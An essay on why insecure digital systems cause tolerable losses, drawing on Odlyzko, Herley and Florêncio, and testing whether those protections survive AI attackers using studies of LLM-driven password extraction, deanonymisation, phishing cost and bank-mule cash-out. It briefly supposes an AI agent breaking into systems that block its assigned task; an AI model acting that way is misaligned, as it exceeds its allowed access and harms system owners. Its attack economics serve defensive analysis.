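# Why exploitable systems stay usable, and whether those reasons survive AI attackers

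## Why insecure systems are tolerated, and how to test each reason

Computer security has never come close to fully protecting digital systems from misuse. Payment cards, bank accounts, email, office networks and phone apps all have weaknesses that someone could use to steal, deceive or break in. A system with such a weakness is an *exploitable system*, and nearly every digital system of any size is one.

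Most users nevertheless come to little harm in any one year. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Estimating the cost of pure cybercrime to Australian individuals* reports a 2019 survey of 11,840 adults, in which 14% had suffered a pure cybercrime (one directed at computers and networks themselves) in the previous twelve months and 34% had suffered one at some time. Although 14% is not a small share, people go on banking and shopping online. Harm of this kind is a *tolerable loss*, meaning that it is low enough that people keep using the system and someone can afford to pay for it.

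In *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley asked, "Why isn't everyone hacked every day?" Attacks keep multiplying and most users neglect even basic precautions, so if security is only as good as its weakest link, the worst outcomes should happen all the time. Herley suggested that the answer may lie in economics. He and his colleague Dinei Florêncio had already argued in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that a mass attack must be profitable on average across everyone it targets, and that many attacks cannot be.

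### Defences borrowed from the physical world

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, argues more broadly that people cannot build secure systems and could not live with them if they did. He sketches this argument in the slides of *How to live and prosper with insecure cyberinfrastructure* and gives a fuller version in *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (Odlyzko, 2010). The paper opens with a Martian who reads the press and concludes that computing is in a security crisis, as it would have ten, twenty or thirty years earlier. Throughout that time, security professionals had warned that some great disaster, such as the collapse of a major bank, would finally make society listen. That disaster had not come, and the banks that failed in 2008 did so for other reasons.

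In a 2019 essay, excerpted at length in Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven't destroyed America* (2019), Odlyzko also found it odd that nothing terrible had happened even though organisations mostly left simple tools for strengthening security unused. These tools had existed for decades, and none required rebuilding a system from scratch.

Odlyzko argues that society has used the old defences of the physical world to make up for the defects of digital systems. Those systems are tied to what he calls Humanspace: physical objects, institutions, laws, lawyers and the many relations between people. A thief who gets into an account usually finds little of immediate value there, and leaves traces that investigators can follow. Odlyzko rejects the picture in John Perry Barlow's 1996 manifesto "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", which described a realm of pure information, separate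 from the physical world and with no need for its governments. In such a realm, Odlyzko argues, anyone who stole a password or broke an encryption key could do unlimited damage.

Delay is prominent among those defences. The main difference between digital systems and the physical world is that digital actions are cheaper, reach further and happen faster, which makes them both useful and dangerous. The telegraph, the telephone and the aeroplane created the same problem, and society dealt with it by slowing things down. Odlyzko's example is voting. Every electronic voting system then in use had turned out to be suspect, so election authorities were moving towards machines that also produce a physical record for officials to audit. Paper ballots have a long history of tampering, but people know how to limit it. Combining the two gives tolerable security even though each is insecure.

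Context also protects insecure systems, and his example is the fax. While technologists of the 1980s were perfecting secure digital signatures, businesses adopted faxed ones, which are easy to forge. Faxed signatures worked because a single forged fax can seldom do serious harm. A fax normally arrives in the middle of a transaction that also involves meetings, phone calls, emails and bank transfers, so forging it doesn't give the forger control of the whole transaction.

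Delay and context are properties of the system, but other parts of Odlyzko's argument are explicit premises about the attacker. Attackers are human and make mistakes. Even clever ones usually need helpers once they work on a large scale, and a growing organisation has more chances to make mistakes. Some of these helpers launder the proceeds, such as *money mules*, who receive stolen money in their accounts and pass it on in a form that nobody can recall. Attackers also have limited resources, so many weaknesses long known in principle went unexploited.

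He extended the list in a 2019 interview with Communications of the ACM. Criminals, he said, almost always want to take data or money without revealing who they are or destroying the systems they enter. They seldom break in without making mistakes, partly because large software is so convoluted that it confuses intruders too. Even the makers of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, let it spread beyond its target. Only sophisticated adversaries with ample resources and time can mount a massive attack, which in practice means states and possibly some terrorist or criminal organisations.

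These observations describe the attackers of 2010 and 2019, and some of Odlyzko's design advice also depends on them. He recommended that engineers "build dirty", with many overlapping checks, logs that intruders cannot erase, and deliberately obscure code that attackers must solve like a puzzle. The logs and checks would hinder any intruder, but the puzzles help only as long as solving them takes the attacker more time or expertise than the prize is worth.

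### How large the losses have been

Odlyzko's argument holds only if losses have stayed bearable, and they have been hard to measure. In 2011 the British government published an estimate by the contractor Detica that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year, about 1.8% of GDP. Few experts believed it, and the Ministry of Defence's chief scientist asked for a better estimate. Anderson, Barton and colleagues responded with *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), which they believed was the first systematic study of those costs.

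They separated four things that earlier estimates had combined: what criminals take in, what victims lose directly, what society loses indirectly (for instance, trade that never happens because people fear fraud) and what everyone spends on defence. They also sorted crimes by how much computers had changed them. Seven years later, most of the same team repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). They found that the costs per citizen had hardly changed, even though phones had replaced PCs as the ordinary consumer's device and many services had moved to the cloud.

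| Yearly cost per citizen, in dollars, euros or pounds | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Old crimes now committed online, such as tax and welfare fraud | low hundreds | low hundreds |
| Crimes whose methods computers changed, such as card fraud | a few to a few tens | tens |
| New computer crimes, such as fake antivirus software | tens of cents | tens of cents |

By 2019 about half of all property crime, by volume and by value, was online. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value since 2012 but fallen slightly as a share of all payments, because the payment system had grown faster. Clayton (2019) summed this up in the talk *Plus Ça Change*: "Tech has changed markedly, but economics is much the same".

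Crime that earns criminals little can still cost everyone else a lot. Anderson and colleagues found that the botnet (a network of hijacked computers) behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over a billion dollars on keeping spam out. Their estimates of business lost through fear of payment fraud total about $30 billion a year worldwide, roughly three times the card fraud itself, though they marked those estimates as highly uncertain. Thefts stay tolerable partly because people spend heavily on preventing them and avoid transactions that they think are risky.

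American figures since then are less reassuring. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than 1 million complaints in 2025, up from 288,000 in 2015, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*. AARP, which represents older Americans, gives the reported losses for 2025 as $20.9 billion, up 26% in a year. Internet use did not grow nearly that much. But complaint counts depend on who chooses to complain, and surveys of the whole population in England and Wales show no such rise. They estimated 9.3 million crimes in the year to June 2025, which LBC, a British broadcaster, reported as 17% below the level of 2016/17. For the following year, the Office for National Statistics estimated 9.7 million, with no statistically significant change.

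The mix within those totals has shifted from hacking toward fraud. The Office for National Statistics estimates that in the year to March 2025, fraud in England and Wales rose 31% to 4.2 million incidents, while computer misuse, which covers hacking and viruses, fell 32% to about 692,000.

### What the figures can miss

Specialists distrust estimates of cybercrime losses, and *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why. Most people who answer a survey have lost nothing, and a very few have lost a great deal. Suppose one person in a survey of 1,000 reports a loss of $50,000. That answer alone adds $50 to the average and, across some 200 million adults, $10 billion to the national estimate. Nobody checks whether it is true. Errors do not cancel out, because respondents can exaggerate a loss without limit but cannot report one below zero. When the US Federal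 Trade Commission surveyed identity theft in 2006, its researchers discarded two answers out of about 5,000. Keeping them would have raised the estimate by $37.3 billion, to about three times its size.

Complaint figures, by contrast, can understate losses. The FBI recorded $32.3 million in ransomware losses for 2025, from more than 3,600 complaints, but Security Point Break (2026) reports the bureau's warning that many victims leave out downtime, lost business and repair costs. Anderson and colleagues thought their own material was so uneven that they declined to publish totals.

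The comparison of payment fraud with payment volume is therefore the most reliable finding, since it rests mainly on the payment industry's own records and compares the same measures over time. However, Anderson and colleagues suspected that part of the fall in British banks' reported losses after 2008 came from banks shifting losses onto merchants and cardholders.

Better surveys would still miss a rare catastrophe that has not happened yet. When the security writer Bruce Schneier discussed Odlyzko's essay in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay* (2019), one reader pointed out that in fields like this one the rarest events can do most of the damage. Suppose a disaster strikes on average once in fifty years, with the same chance every year. The probability of seeing none in thirty years is 0.98 to the thirtieth power, or about 55%, so thirty years without one is only weak evidence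 against the risk. In *A Rubicon*, Geer gives a reason to expect such disasters: so many people depend on the same systems that they can all suffer losses at once.

Odlyzko agrees that one or more digital Pearl Harbors will almost surely come, but asks readers to weigh them against hurricanes, wars and financial crashes. He suggests that no cyber disaster had yet hurt a large population as badly as Hurricane Maria hurt Puerto Rico in 2017. The nearest candidates in that period were WannaCry and NotPetya, two pieces of self-spreading malware that went around the world the same year. Clayton puts the damage from both at perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion. NotPetya was the work of a state, and the 2019 study expresses doubt about whether to count it as cybercrime. It is a difficult case for anyone who explains low losses by what criminals can earn, because its makers were not trying to make money.

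### Looking for a general law

*What can we learn from insecure domains?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI, raises the puzzle in its most general form. It discusses cryptocurrency, ordinary computers, AI agents and nuclear weapons, and asks what general law allows things that look so dangerous to be "both deeply flawed and basically fine simultaneously". Some of the post's claims are exaggerated (a commenter disputes that basically every computer on the internet carries malware), but the question still stands.

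One of several answers was that users stick to known paths where the chance of loss is small. The author liked this answer and noted that people of ordinary intelligence already share the internet with malware written by very clever people, but asked whether they would still manage if the malware were written by an AI far cleverer than any human. One reply was that people would go on avoiding the bad parts of almost everything, except where avoidance is impossible. Although a computer can reject a packet of data, a person cannot refuse to be hit by a bullet, and an online shop has to respond to strangers to sell anything.

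The most persistent critic rejected the search for a general law. This commenter argued that nuclear deterrence and cryptocurrency work on different principles, so knowing what keeps one stable does little to explain the other. The commenter preferred to take each danger separately, find the obstacle that stopped it, and collect between 5 and 100 such explanations. The author considered these "just so" stories, too convenient to explain a recurring pattern. Another commenter doubted that the pattern exists, because many people have lost money to cryptocurrency scams and fraudsters took on the order of a hundred billion dollars in pandemic relief funds.

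The critic is right about method. Odlyzko's reasons are of different kinds. A forged fax fails because of the phone call that comes with it, while a laundering ring fails because somebody in it is careless. If the attackers change, the phone call could remain just as useful while the carelessness disappears. But the author's worry about cleverer attackers applies to every explanation on the list, so each one needs checking against it.

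### AI attackers, and five questions

An *AI agent* is an AI model that takes actions with software tools, often over many steps without supervision. An *AI attacker* is either a person who uses AI agents to attack, or an AI agent that breaks into systems without a criminal directing it. A fraudster with a hundred agents still wants money, has to get it out through the banking system and can go to prison. But an agent that breaks into a system because it blocks an assigned task may have no use for money, and nobody can arrest it.

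AI already plays a small part in reported fraud. The FBI published its first separate count of AI-related complaints for 2025. *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (Security Boulevard, 2026) reports 22,364 such complaints, with losses of almost $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The true share is probably higher, since victims often cannot tell whether a scammer used AI.

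Five questions show how much a given protection depends on the attacker being an ordinary human criminal.

- Would it still hold if the attacker acted much faster? A bank's fraud team may need hours to notice a theft.
- Would it hold if the attacker could work on far more targets at once? Some people are safe only because nobody has time for them.
- Would it hold if the attacker were much more expert? Obscure code and rare technical knowledge protect a system only from those who lack the skill.
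- Does it need the attacker to want money? Obstacles to laundering do nothing against someone who wants to destroy, to spy or to finish a task.
- Does it need the attacker to fear being caught?

The fax example shows how to apply the questions. Speed gains a forger almost nothing, because the deal still waits for the meeting and the bank transfer. Sending a thousand forged faxes gains little either, if each arrives in a transaction that the forger does not control. Greater skill is the main threat, because an attacker who could fake the phone call and the emails as convincingly as the signature would control most of the context that made the fax safe. Only the meeting and the bank's own checks would be left. The attacker's desire for money and fear of arrest matter little here.

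Odlyzko's premises about attackers look more fragile. Attackers are held back by human error, scarce resources and the long preparation that a massive attack requires. These are limits of speed, scale or skill, so anything that relaxes them directly weakens the protection. The need for helpers is less fragile, at least for thieves, because stolen money has to pass through somebody's account however clever the theft.

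Fear of arrest may matter less than it seems. Clayton observed in 2019 that criminals still did not expect to be caught, and were mostly right. If losses stayed tolerable while the police caught so few people, something other than fear of arrest was mainly limiting them, and an attacker without that fear would make less difference than one might expect. The larger uncertainty is how much AI will help defenders. AI systems are getting better at both finding and repairing software flaws, as Schneier notes, so a protection that fails against a faster attacker may work again once the defender is equally fast. That depends on whether the defender can act on what the AI finds, and in many organisations a person still has to approve and install each repair.

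## Why most people with weak passwords are left alone

Florêncio and Herley cite a survey by the security company Webroot in which 20% of users had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Anyone who knows these users could guess such a password, yet most of them never lose money that way. Their paper *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* argues that a mass attack has to make a profit on average, so a weakness that would ruin one person may never be worth exploiting.

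### A million dogs' names

Suppose 1% of a bank's customers use their dog's name as their password, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of customers, say from social media, and the bank username for 1%. Multiplying the three percentages gives one customer in a million whose account the program can open. If that account holds $100, the attacker gets $100 for researching a million people, or a hundredth of a cent per person.

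A trick that simple would also attract imitators. If 100 attackers try it, they all get into the same account and fail everywhere else, so the average take per attacker falls to $1, far less than it costs to find out a million dogs' names.

Florêncio and Herley made up the percentages, and multiplying them is valid only if they are unrelated. They may not be, since people who post constantly about their dogs may be more likely to use the dogs' names as passwords. But even if that made the attack succeed a hundred times as often, the attacker would earn only a cent per person researched, before rivals took their share.

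A mass attacker's profit depends on the precautions of all the potential victims together, which Florêncio and Herley call a sum-of-efforts defence. Careless people therefore benefit from careful ones. If enough customers choose better passwords, the attack loses money and nobody runs it, so customers who use their dog's name as a password are spared too. But a jealous former partner who knows the dog's name and wants one particular account doesn't care about average returns, so against that attacker the victim is only as safe as their weakest precaution.

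Most stolen email accounts also don't give an attacker access to the owner's bank account. The attacker can use the email account to reset the bank password only if the bank has that address on file, the attacker can find the bank username, and the bank sends reset links by email.

Some weaknesses also go unused because an easier target is available. Researchers found a way to make European shop terminals accept a stolen card without the right PIN. Those terminals also accepted American cards, which needed no PIN, so criminals had little reason to use this attack. This protection lasts only as long as the easier targets exist and attackers have too little time to go after both.

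### How an attacker chooses targets

Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, turned this reasoning into a model of any attacker who wants money. It starts from one condition, in which G is the gain from an attempt, C is its cost and E{G} is the average gain over all attempts:

E{G} − C > 0

The average includes failed attempts. The cost includes finding victims and *cash-out*, which means turning access to an account or machine into money the attacker can keep. Herley argues that this cost is never zero. If it were, criminals would attack everyone all the time, and spam would swamp all other traffic.

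In a *scalable attack*, such as mass phishing (fake messages that ask for passwords) or a computer virus, attacking twice as many people takes hardly any more effort. In a targeted attack, effort rises in proportion to the number of people, because the attacker must do some work for each one. Herley classes most known types of attack as targeted, including guessing a password from someone's pets and football team, and *spear phishing*, which uses emails written for one recipient.

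Scalable attacks reach nearly everyone, but defenders notice them and rival criminals copy them. Targeted attacks are harder to spot, but they are profitable only against people worth more than average to the attacker. As a result, according to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, "most users never experience most attacks".

The targeted attacker therefore has to know whom to choose. A *viable target* is someone who would fall to the attack and from whom the attacker could take more than the attack costs. Let d be the share of the population that is viable, and let T be the share of attempts that must succeed for the attacker to break even. The attacker cannot see who is viable and has to rely on clues such as occupation or address. By Bayes' theorem, when d is small and the clues are far from conclusive, the chance that a person who shows the clues is viable is roughly

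d × (share of viable people who show the clues) ÷ (share of other people who show them)

This chance must be at least T, so the clues must be at least T/d times as common among viable people as among everyone else.

In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is viable and one attempt in 20 must succeed, so T/d is 1/20 divided by 1/10,000, or 500. In a population of a million, 100 people are viable. Suppose the clues pick out 50 of them. At one success in 20, the attacker can make at most 1,000 attempts, so no more than 950 of the other 999,900 people may show the same clues.

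Real tests seldom separate people so well. Herley gives the example of mammograms, which flag about 94% of women with breast cancer and 6.5% of those without it, a ratio of 14.5. The ratio for diagnosing appendicitis is 7.8. Doctors needed decades of work and millions of confirmed cases to reach those figures, while an attacker who has found few victims does not yet know what victims have in common.

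An attacker who is stricter about the clues succeeds in a larger share of attempts but misses more of the viable people. In Herley's hypothetical example, one person in 100,000 is viable and one attempt in ten must succeed. The attacker then needs a test for viability so strict that it finds fewer than 1% of the viable people. The rest are never attacked, although the attack would have worked on them.

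### When an attempt costs a hundredth as much

AI could change this result by making each attempt cheaper. Suppose an attempt costs $50 and a success brings in $1,000, so Herley's T is 1 in 20. If AI cuts the cost to 50 cents and the gain stays the same, T falls to 1 in 2,000 and the required ratio falls from 500 to 5.

| Cost of one attempt | Attempts that must succeed (T) | How many times commoner the clues must be among viable people |
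|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 20 | 500 |
| $5 | 1 in 200 | 50 |
| $0.50 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| $0.10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 (no clues needed) |

Doctors achieve a ratio higher than 5 with either test. In the population of a million, an attacker who could recognise viable people as accurately as a mammogram detects cancer would approach 94 viable people and about 65,000 others, and would take $94,000. The campaign would cost more than $3 million at $50 an attempt, but about $33,000 at 50 cents.

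Even at 50 cents an attempt, attacking a million people would cost $500,000, and the 100 viable targets would yield only $100,000. The attacker would still have to choose whom to attack unless the cost per attempt fell another fivefold, to 10 cents.

The hundredfold cut must apply to the whole cost of an attempt, which is a strong assumption. If $5 of the original $50 pays for something that AI does not make cheaper, such as accounts or phone numbers that the attacker must keep replacing, the cost falls only to $5.45 and the required ratio falls only to about 55. But cheaper attempts also make more people viable, because smaller thefts now cover the cost. This raises d and lowers the required ratio further, although the newly viable people are worth less to the attacker.

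### What cheaper attacks leave in place

An attacker's gain from each victim depends on how much the victim has and how much of it the attacker can keep. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen bank password usually needs money mules, and making attempts easier does not provide them. The experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) largely agreed that ransom payments likewise depend on the victim's finances, backups and insurance rather than on the attacker's sophistication.

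Fraud detection also reduces the attacker's average gain. If a bank blocks 99% of thefts, that gain falls a hundredfold, which cancels a hundredfold fall in the cost of an attempt. Florêncio and Herley point out that the bank may run several checks, any one of which can stop the theft.

Competition also limits what each attacker can earn. *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* (Schneier, 2012) quotes an essay by Florêncio and Herley that compares spamming and password theft to unregulated fishing. Newcomers keep arriving as long as there is money to be made, and they drive down the average return. The easiest victims may be the least rewarding, because so many thieves reach them. If 100 attackers each have a 5% chance of getting into the same account, five of them succeed on average. The average return per attacker is the same whether those five share the money or the first one in changes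 the password and keeps it all.

Competition limits criminals' profits but not the damage they do, which can be far larger, as it was with spam. If attempts become cheaper, more attackers can break even on the same pool of money, and the public faces more attempts before attacking stops being profitable. Some readers of Schneier's post objected that organised groups with specialist skills earn millions, so the comparison with fishing best fits simple crimes that many criminals attempt.

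Herley deliberately left out attackers who do not want money, and who therefore do not need an attack to be profitable. He mentions Mat Honan, a journalist whose attackers spent several hours getting into his accounts and then wiped several of his devices, without taking any money. Most people escaped such attacks because there were too few attackers. Herley calculated that even if there were two million of them, the world's two billion internet users would outnumber them a thousand to one. AI agents weaken that protection because one person can run many of them, and each can work on a different target.

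### Attacks that are both broad and tailored

In May 2025, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would soon change the economics of attacks. They used a simple formula:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a flaw and developing a way to use it

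Until then, they argued, attackers had to choose between spending heavily on one rich target, such as a bank, and attacking millions of people in the same way. Ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) became popular because almost everyone wants their files back. Any given computer probably holds something a blackmailer could make more money from than the locked files. Paying a person to look for it on a million computers would cost too much, but a language model can do the search.

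Carlini and colleagues searched for passwords in half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company, using language models and an ordinary tool that companies use to find sensitive data in their own files. The ordinary tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were passwords. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of the items it flagged were correct. The models cost roughly $60 to $100 to run on all the emails, compared with $1.50 for the ordinary tool, so they were worth using only if each password was worth more than about 40 cents. The researchers warn that these emails date from a time when people sent passwords by email much more often.

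The models also worked in languages that the ordinary tool handled badly. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the ordinary tool found 21 passwords in each language, less than a tenth of what it found in English. The number the language model found varied by no more than 6% across ten languages.

Finding passwords faster improves on an old method. The more novel test was to give a model all of each employee's emails and ask it to describe the people that employee wrote to. Without further help, it correctly identified an employee who was having an affair with a colleague. Of the models tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do this reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

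Herley's problem of rare targets reappeared when researchers had a model search a million images from the web for sensitive financial information. The model could read every image, but most contained nothing worth finding. It flagged 210 as potentially sensitive, and only 12 of those were. At about a cent per image, the search cost about $10,000, or more than $800 for each useful picture.

The researchers reached a similar conclusion about little-used software. A model examined 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, for $270. It reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious. Companies with millions of users paid an average reward of $501 for the main type of flaw the model found, so the researchers thought criminals were highly unlikely to profit from one in an extension with so few users.

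Carlini and colleagues therefore judged many of their attacks still too expensive to run widely. They expected that to change, because GPT-4o mini found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had at its launch, for less than a hundredth of the price. They also thought the models' mistakes would matter less to criminals than to ordinary businesses. If a tenth of the attempts fail because the model hallucinates, the criminal loses about a tenth of the income. That holds when a failed attempt has few other consequences for the attacker, but one that alerts the bank could end the whole campaign.

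In one test, a model filled in the forms for a $500 transfer on a banking website by itself, at a cost of about $3. The real bank would still have stopped the payment, because it asks the customer for a second confirmation before sending money to a new recipient.

### What has changed since

By 2026, tailored phishing emails had become very cheap to write. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating an email based on a person's public social media posts at between 0.2 and 0.4 cents. This is still a targeted attack in Herley's terms, because a second email costs as much as the first. But a million emails would cost only $2,000 to $4,000, so the difference between targeted and scalable attacks hardly matters when writing them. These figures exclude the work of gathering the posts, getting the emails past spam filters, dealing with the replies and getting the money out.

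Research on individual people has become cheaper too. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names and other direct identifiers from online profiles, then asked AI agents to work out whose they were. The agents correctly identified 226 of 338 users (67%) of the technology forum Hacker News. When they gave a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each search cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours.

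These users were easier to identify than most because they had all openly linked their accounts to their professional profiles before the researchers removed the links. Lermen and colleagues also stress that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues. The agents cost less than an investigator but are not necessarily better at identifying people.

Another result seems to bear directly on Herley's d. The researchers also used a different method, which matches accounts within a fixed collection. They estimated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find, the system would still find about 9% of the matches, and 90% of its answers would be correct. In Herley's model, that would require clues about 90,000 times as common among true matches as among other accounts, compared with 500 in his example.

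There are two reasons for caution. When matches are so rare, that accuracy requires no more than about one false alarm per million accounts without a match, and the researchers tested only 5,000 such accounts. A fraudster's task also differs from matching two accounts written by the same person, because those accounts contain evidence of the match. A person's posts may not reveal whether they would fall for a fraud, or whether the fraudster could get the money out afterwards.

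The models' technical ability has changed more clearly, and they can now find flaws in the large programs that most people use. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues wrote that language models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity.

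*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) found that AI had done little to disrupt the business of criminals on underground forums. The study drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from such forums and chat channels, written over more than 15 years. AI had mainly affected schemes that were already highly automated and earned little per victim, such as social media bots, search-result manipulation and some romance scams. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools because ready-made attack scripts were already available and easier to use. The study also found encouraging signs that AI companies' safeguards and competition among criminals were limiting the growth of new schemes.

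*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of a fraud forum on the dark web, found a similar pattern when it divided posts by stage of the fraud. Most of the talk about AI concerned acquiring tools and abilities. In the two stages where criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money, only 8 of more than 1,000 recorded events involved AI.

This is roughly what Herley's model predicts if AI makes it cheaper to approach victims while cashing out remains the bottleneck. However, both studies rely on what people say on forums, and Hughes and colleagues deliberately excluded organised crime groups and states. A group that had successfully automated its fraud would have good reason not to tell its competitors. Hughes and colleagues name administration, customer management and cashing out as tedious work that keeps many criminal businesses small. If AI agents took over that work too, they would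 reduce costs that cheaper emails do not affect.

### Why short passwords were enough

Unlike most of these protections, a limit on password guesses doesn't depend on what an attack costs or earns. In *Do Strong Web Passwords Accomplish Anything?*, Florêncio, Herley and Coskun consider a bank that allows six-digit PINs and locks an account for 24 hours after three wrong guesses. An attacker who guesses three times a day for ten years tries about 11,000 of the million possible PINs, and has roughly a 1% chance of getting in if the customer picked the PIN at random. The bank could also easily notice so many failed guesses.

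Bankers' experience fits this calculation. Virus Bulletin's *Does it matter if my banking password is 'Prague'?* (2015) describes a talk where a security worker at a large bank said they had seen many cases of fraud, but none in which a weak password was the problem. Others in the room agreed. This evidence is anecdotal, but these people would have seen such cases.

A faster attacker gains nothing against this limit, because the bank controls how often anyone can guess. The attacker's motives and fear of arrest make no difference either. Attacking many accounts can help, though, because the limit applies to each account separately. If the bank has 10 million customers, an attacker who makes one random guess at each account can expect to open about ten, and no account shows more than one failed login. Florêncio and colleagues advised large banks to make usernames longer and harder to guess,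 since an attacker who has to guess those too wastes most attempts on accounts that do not exist. A site with few accounts faces much less risk. Criminals automated this kind of guessing long before AI agents existed, so agents add little to it.

Skill matters more, because a limit on the number of guesses doesn't limit their quality. People don't choose passwords at random. Joseph Bonneau analysed 70 million Yahoo passwords and found that ten guesses per account were enough to crack 1% of them, according to *Online passwords are insecure* (2012). Sites can deal with that by banning the most common passwords.

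Passwords based on personal details are harder to ban. The security writer Mark Stockley describes a system called TarGuess, which used details such as a person's name and birthday to guess their password, and succeeded within 100 guesses about 20% of the time. The US standards agency NIST allowed 100 consecutive failures on one account in any 30 days. A hundred guesses at a random six-digit PIN would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding.

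Herley counted password guessing from personal details as a targeted attack because somebody had to look the details up. Cheap research undermines that protection. If an AI agent could collect the details for $2 a person, and a fifth of the passwords could then be guessed within a site's limit on attempts, breaking into each account would cost about $10. This is a rough illustration because it assumes that TarGuess's success rate would hold for other sites and for whatever details the agent found. But a site can respond by allowing fewer guesses or being stricter with unfamiliar devices.

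The limit does not apply if someone steals the site's password file. Sites normally store passwords in scrambled form, but a thief who has the file can test guesses against it on their own computers. *Pushing on String* estimates that a password must withstand about a million guesses to be safe at the login page, but about 100 trillion to be safe after such a theft. Extra strength between those two figures does little good. Few passwords reach the higher figure. Even at Carnegie Mellon University, which required long and complicated passwords, 48% could be guessed within 100 trillion attempts.

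An attacker's speed and skill do matter once the password file has been stolen, and AI improves the skill. *PassGPT+* (2026) found that a program guesses passwords significantly better if it starts from a general language model than if it learns from leaked passwords alone. The main defenses are to keep the file safe and to scramble the passwords so that each guess is slow to test.

Even a strict limit on login attempts fails if the attacker already has the right password. Sophos' *how to hack into 5500 accounts just using credential stuffing* (2021) describes a case in which US prosecutors accused a man of taking $800,000 in a few months from users of an online payroll service. He had allegedly tried passwords already known from elsewhere, hoping people had reused them. An attacker like this needs only one guess per account, so the site has to ask for something besides the password, such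 as a code sent to the customer's phone.

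## Why a stolen bank login is hard to turn into money

Even thieves with the right password take less than their access seems to allow. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which collects figures from British banks, criminals who got into customers' accounts online, by phone or through a banking app took £104.4 million in 2025, the lowest figure since 2014. That is about £2,800 a case, before subtracting any money the banks later recovered. Banks stopped another £240.2 million, or 70p of every £1 criminals tried to take.

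### From the password to the cash

A thief who logs in to somebody else's account can see the balance and order a transfer. Keeping the money is harder, because the bank knows which account received it and can ask for it back.

*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) traces this difficulty to the rules on refunds. In the United States, the federal Regulation E limits a consumer's loss to $50 if the consumer reports the theft promptly, and most banks refund the full amount. A dishonest customer could move savings to a second account under another name, report a theft and collect a refund. A bank can therefore afford to promise refunds only if it can reverse the transfer or show that the customer made it. So banks keep the power to reverse transfers that need only a password. For payments that nobody can reverse, they require more, such as identity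 papers and a signature at a counter, or a card and PIN at a cash machine with a camera.

This argument is inferred from the banks' incentives, but the amounts recovered after real thefts support it. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from American businesses and a charity, reported by the journalist Brian Krebs. The thieves took about $5 million in total, and banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of it. Krebs did not choose these cases at random, so the usual recovery rate could be quite different.

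Stealing in sums too small to notice doesn't work well either. A thief who wants $10,000 in steps of $10 must make 1,000 transfers. For an even chance that none is noticed, each transfer must have less than a 0.07% chance of being noticed.

Thieves therefore rely on money mules. Many mules believe they have a work-from-home job, perhaps as a "clearing agent" for a foreign company. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and sends $8,100 on through a service such as Western Union. The mule signs for that payment and so cannot dispute it. When the victim complains, the victim's bank refunds the $9,000 and tries to take it back from the mule's account. The last column below covers a mule who has only the commission left.

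| | Before anyone notices | Afterwards, if the mule can repay | Afterwards, if the mule has only the $900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 | $0, with a debt of $8,100 |
| Banks | $0 | $0 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

If the mule can repay, the thief has in effect robbed the mule, using the victim's money to trick them. But most mules are poor, so banks often bear much of the loss. In an earlier paper, *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), Florêncio and Herley suggested that banks recover about 30% of the money from mules, the rate reported to Congress for fraudulent cheques.

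A bank that lets a mule send $8,100 abroad is therefore making something like a loan, because it will have to collect from the mule if the incoming payment turns out to be stolen. This gives it a reason to look for customers who receive money and quickly pass it on, and to ask the sending banks whether the payments were genuine. An enquiry can expose a mule weeks before the victims read their statements. Herley concludes in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that a thief can use a mule no more than once or twice before transfers start to bounce.

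Managing mules is also hard. A mule who receives too much money at once may keep it, and one who receives several payments quickly attracts the bank's attention. Spacing the payments out gives the victims time to complain. Florêncio and Herley thought moving as much money as possible through a mule might be harder than stealing passwords.

### More passwords than mules

If every theft needs a login and a mule, the scarcer of the two sets the limit:

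number of thefts = the smaller of (stolen logins) and (mules × transfers per mule)

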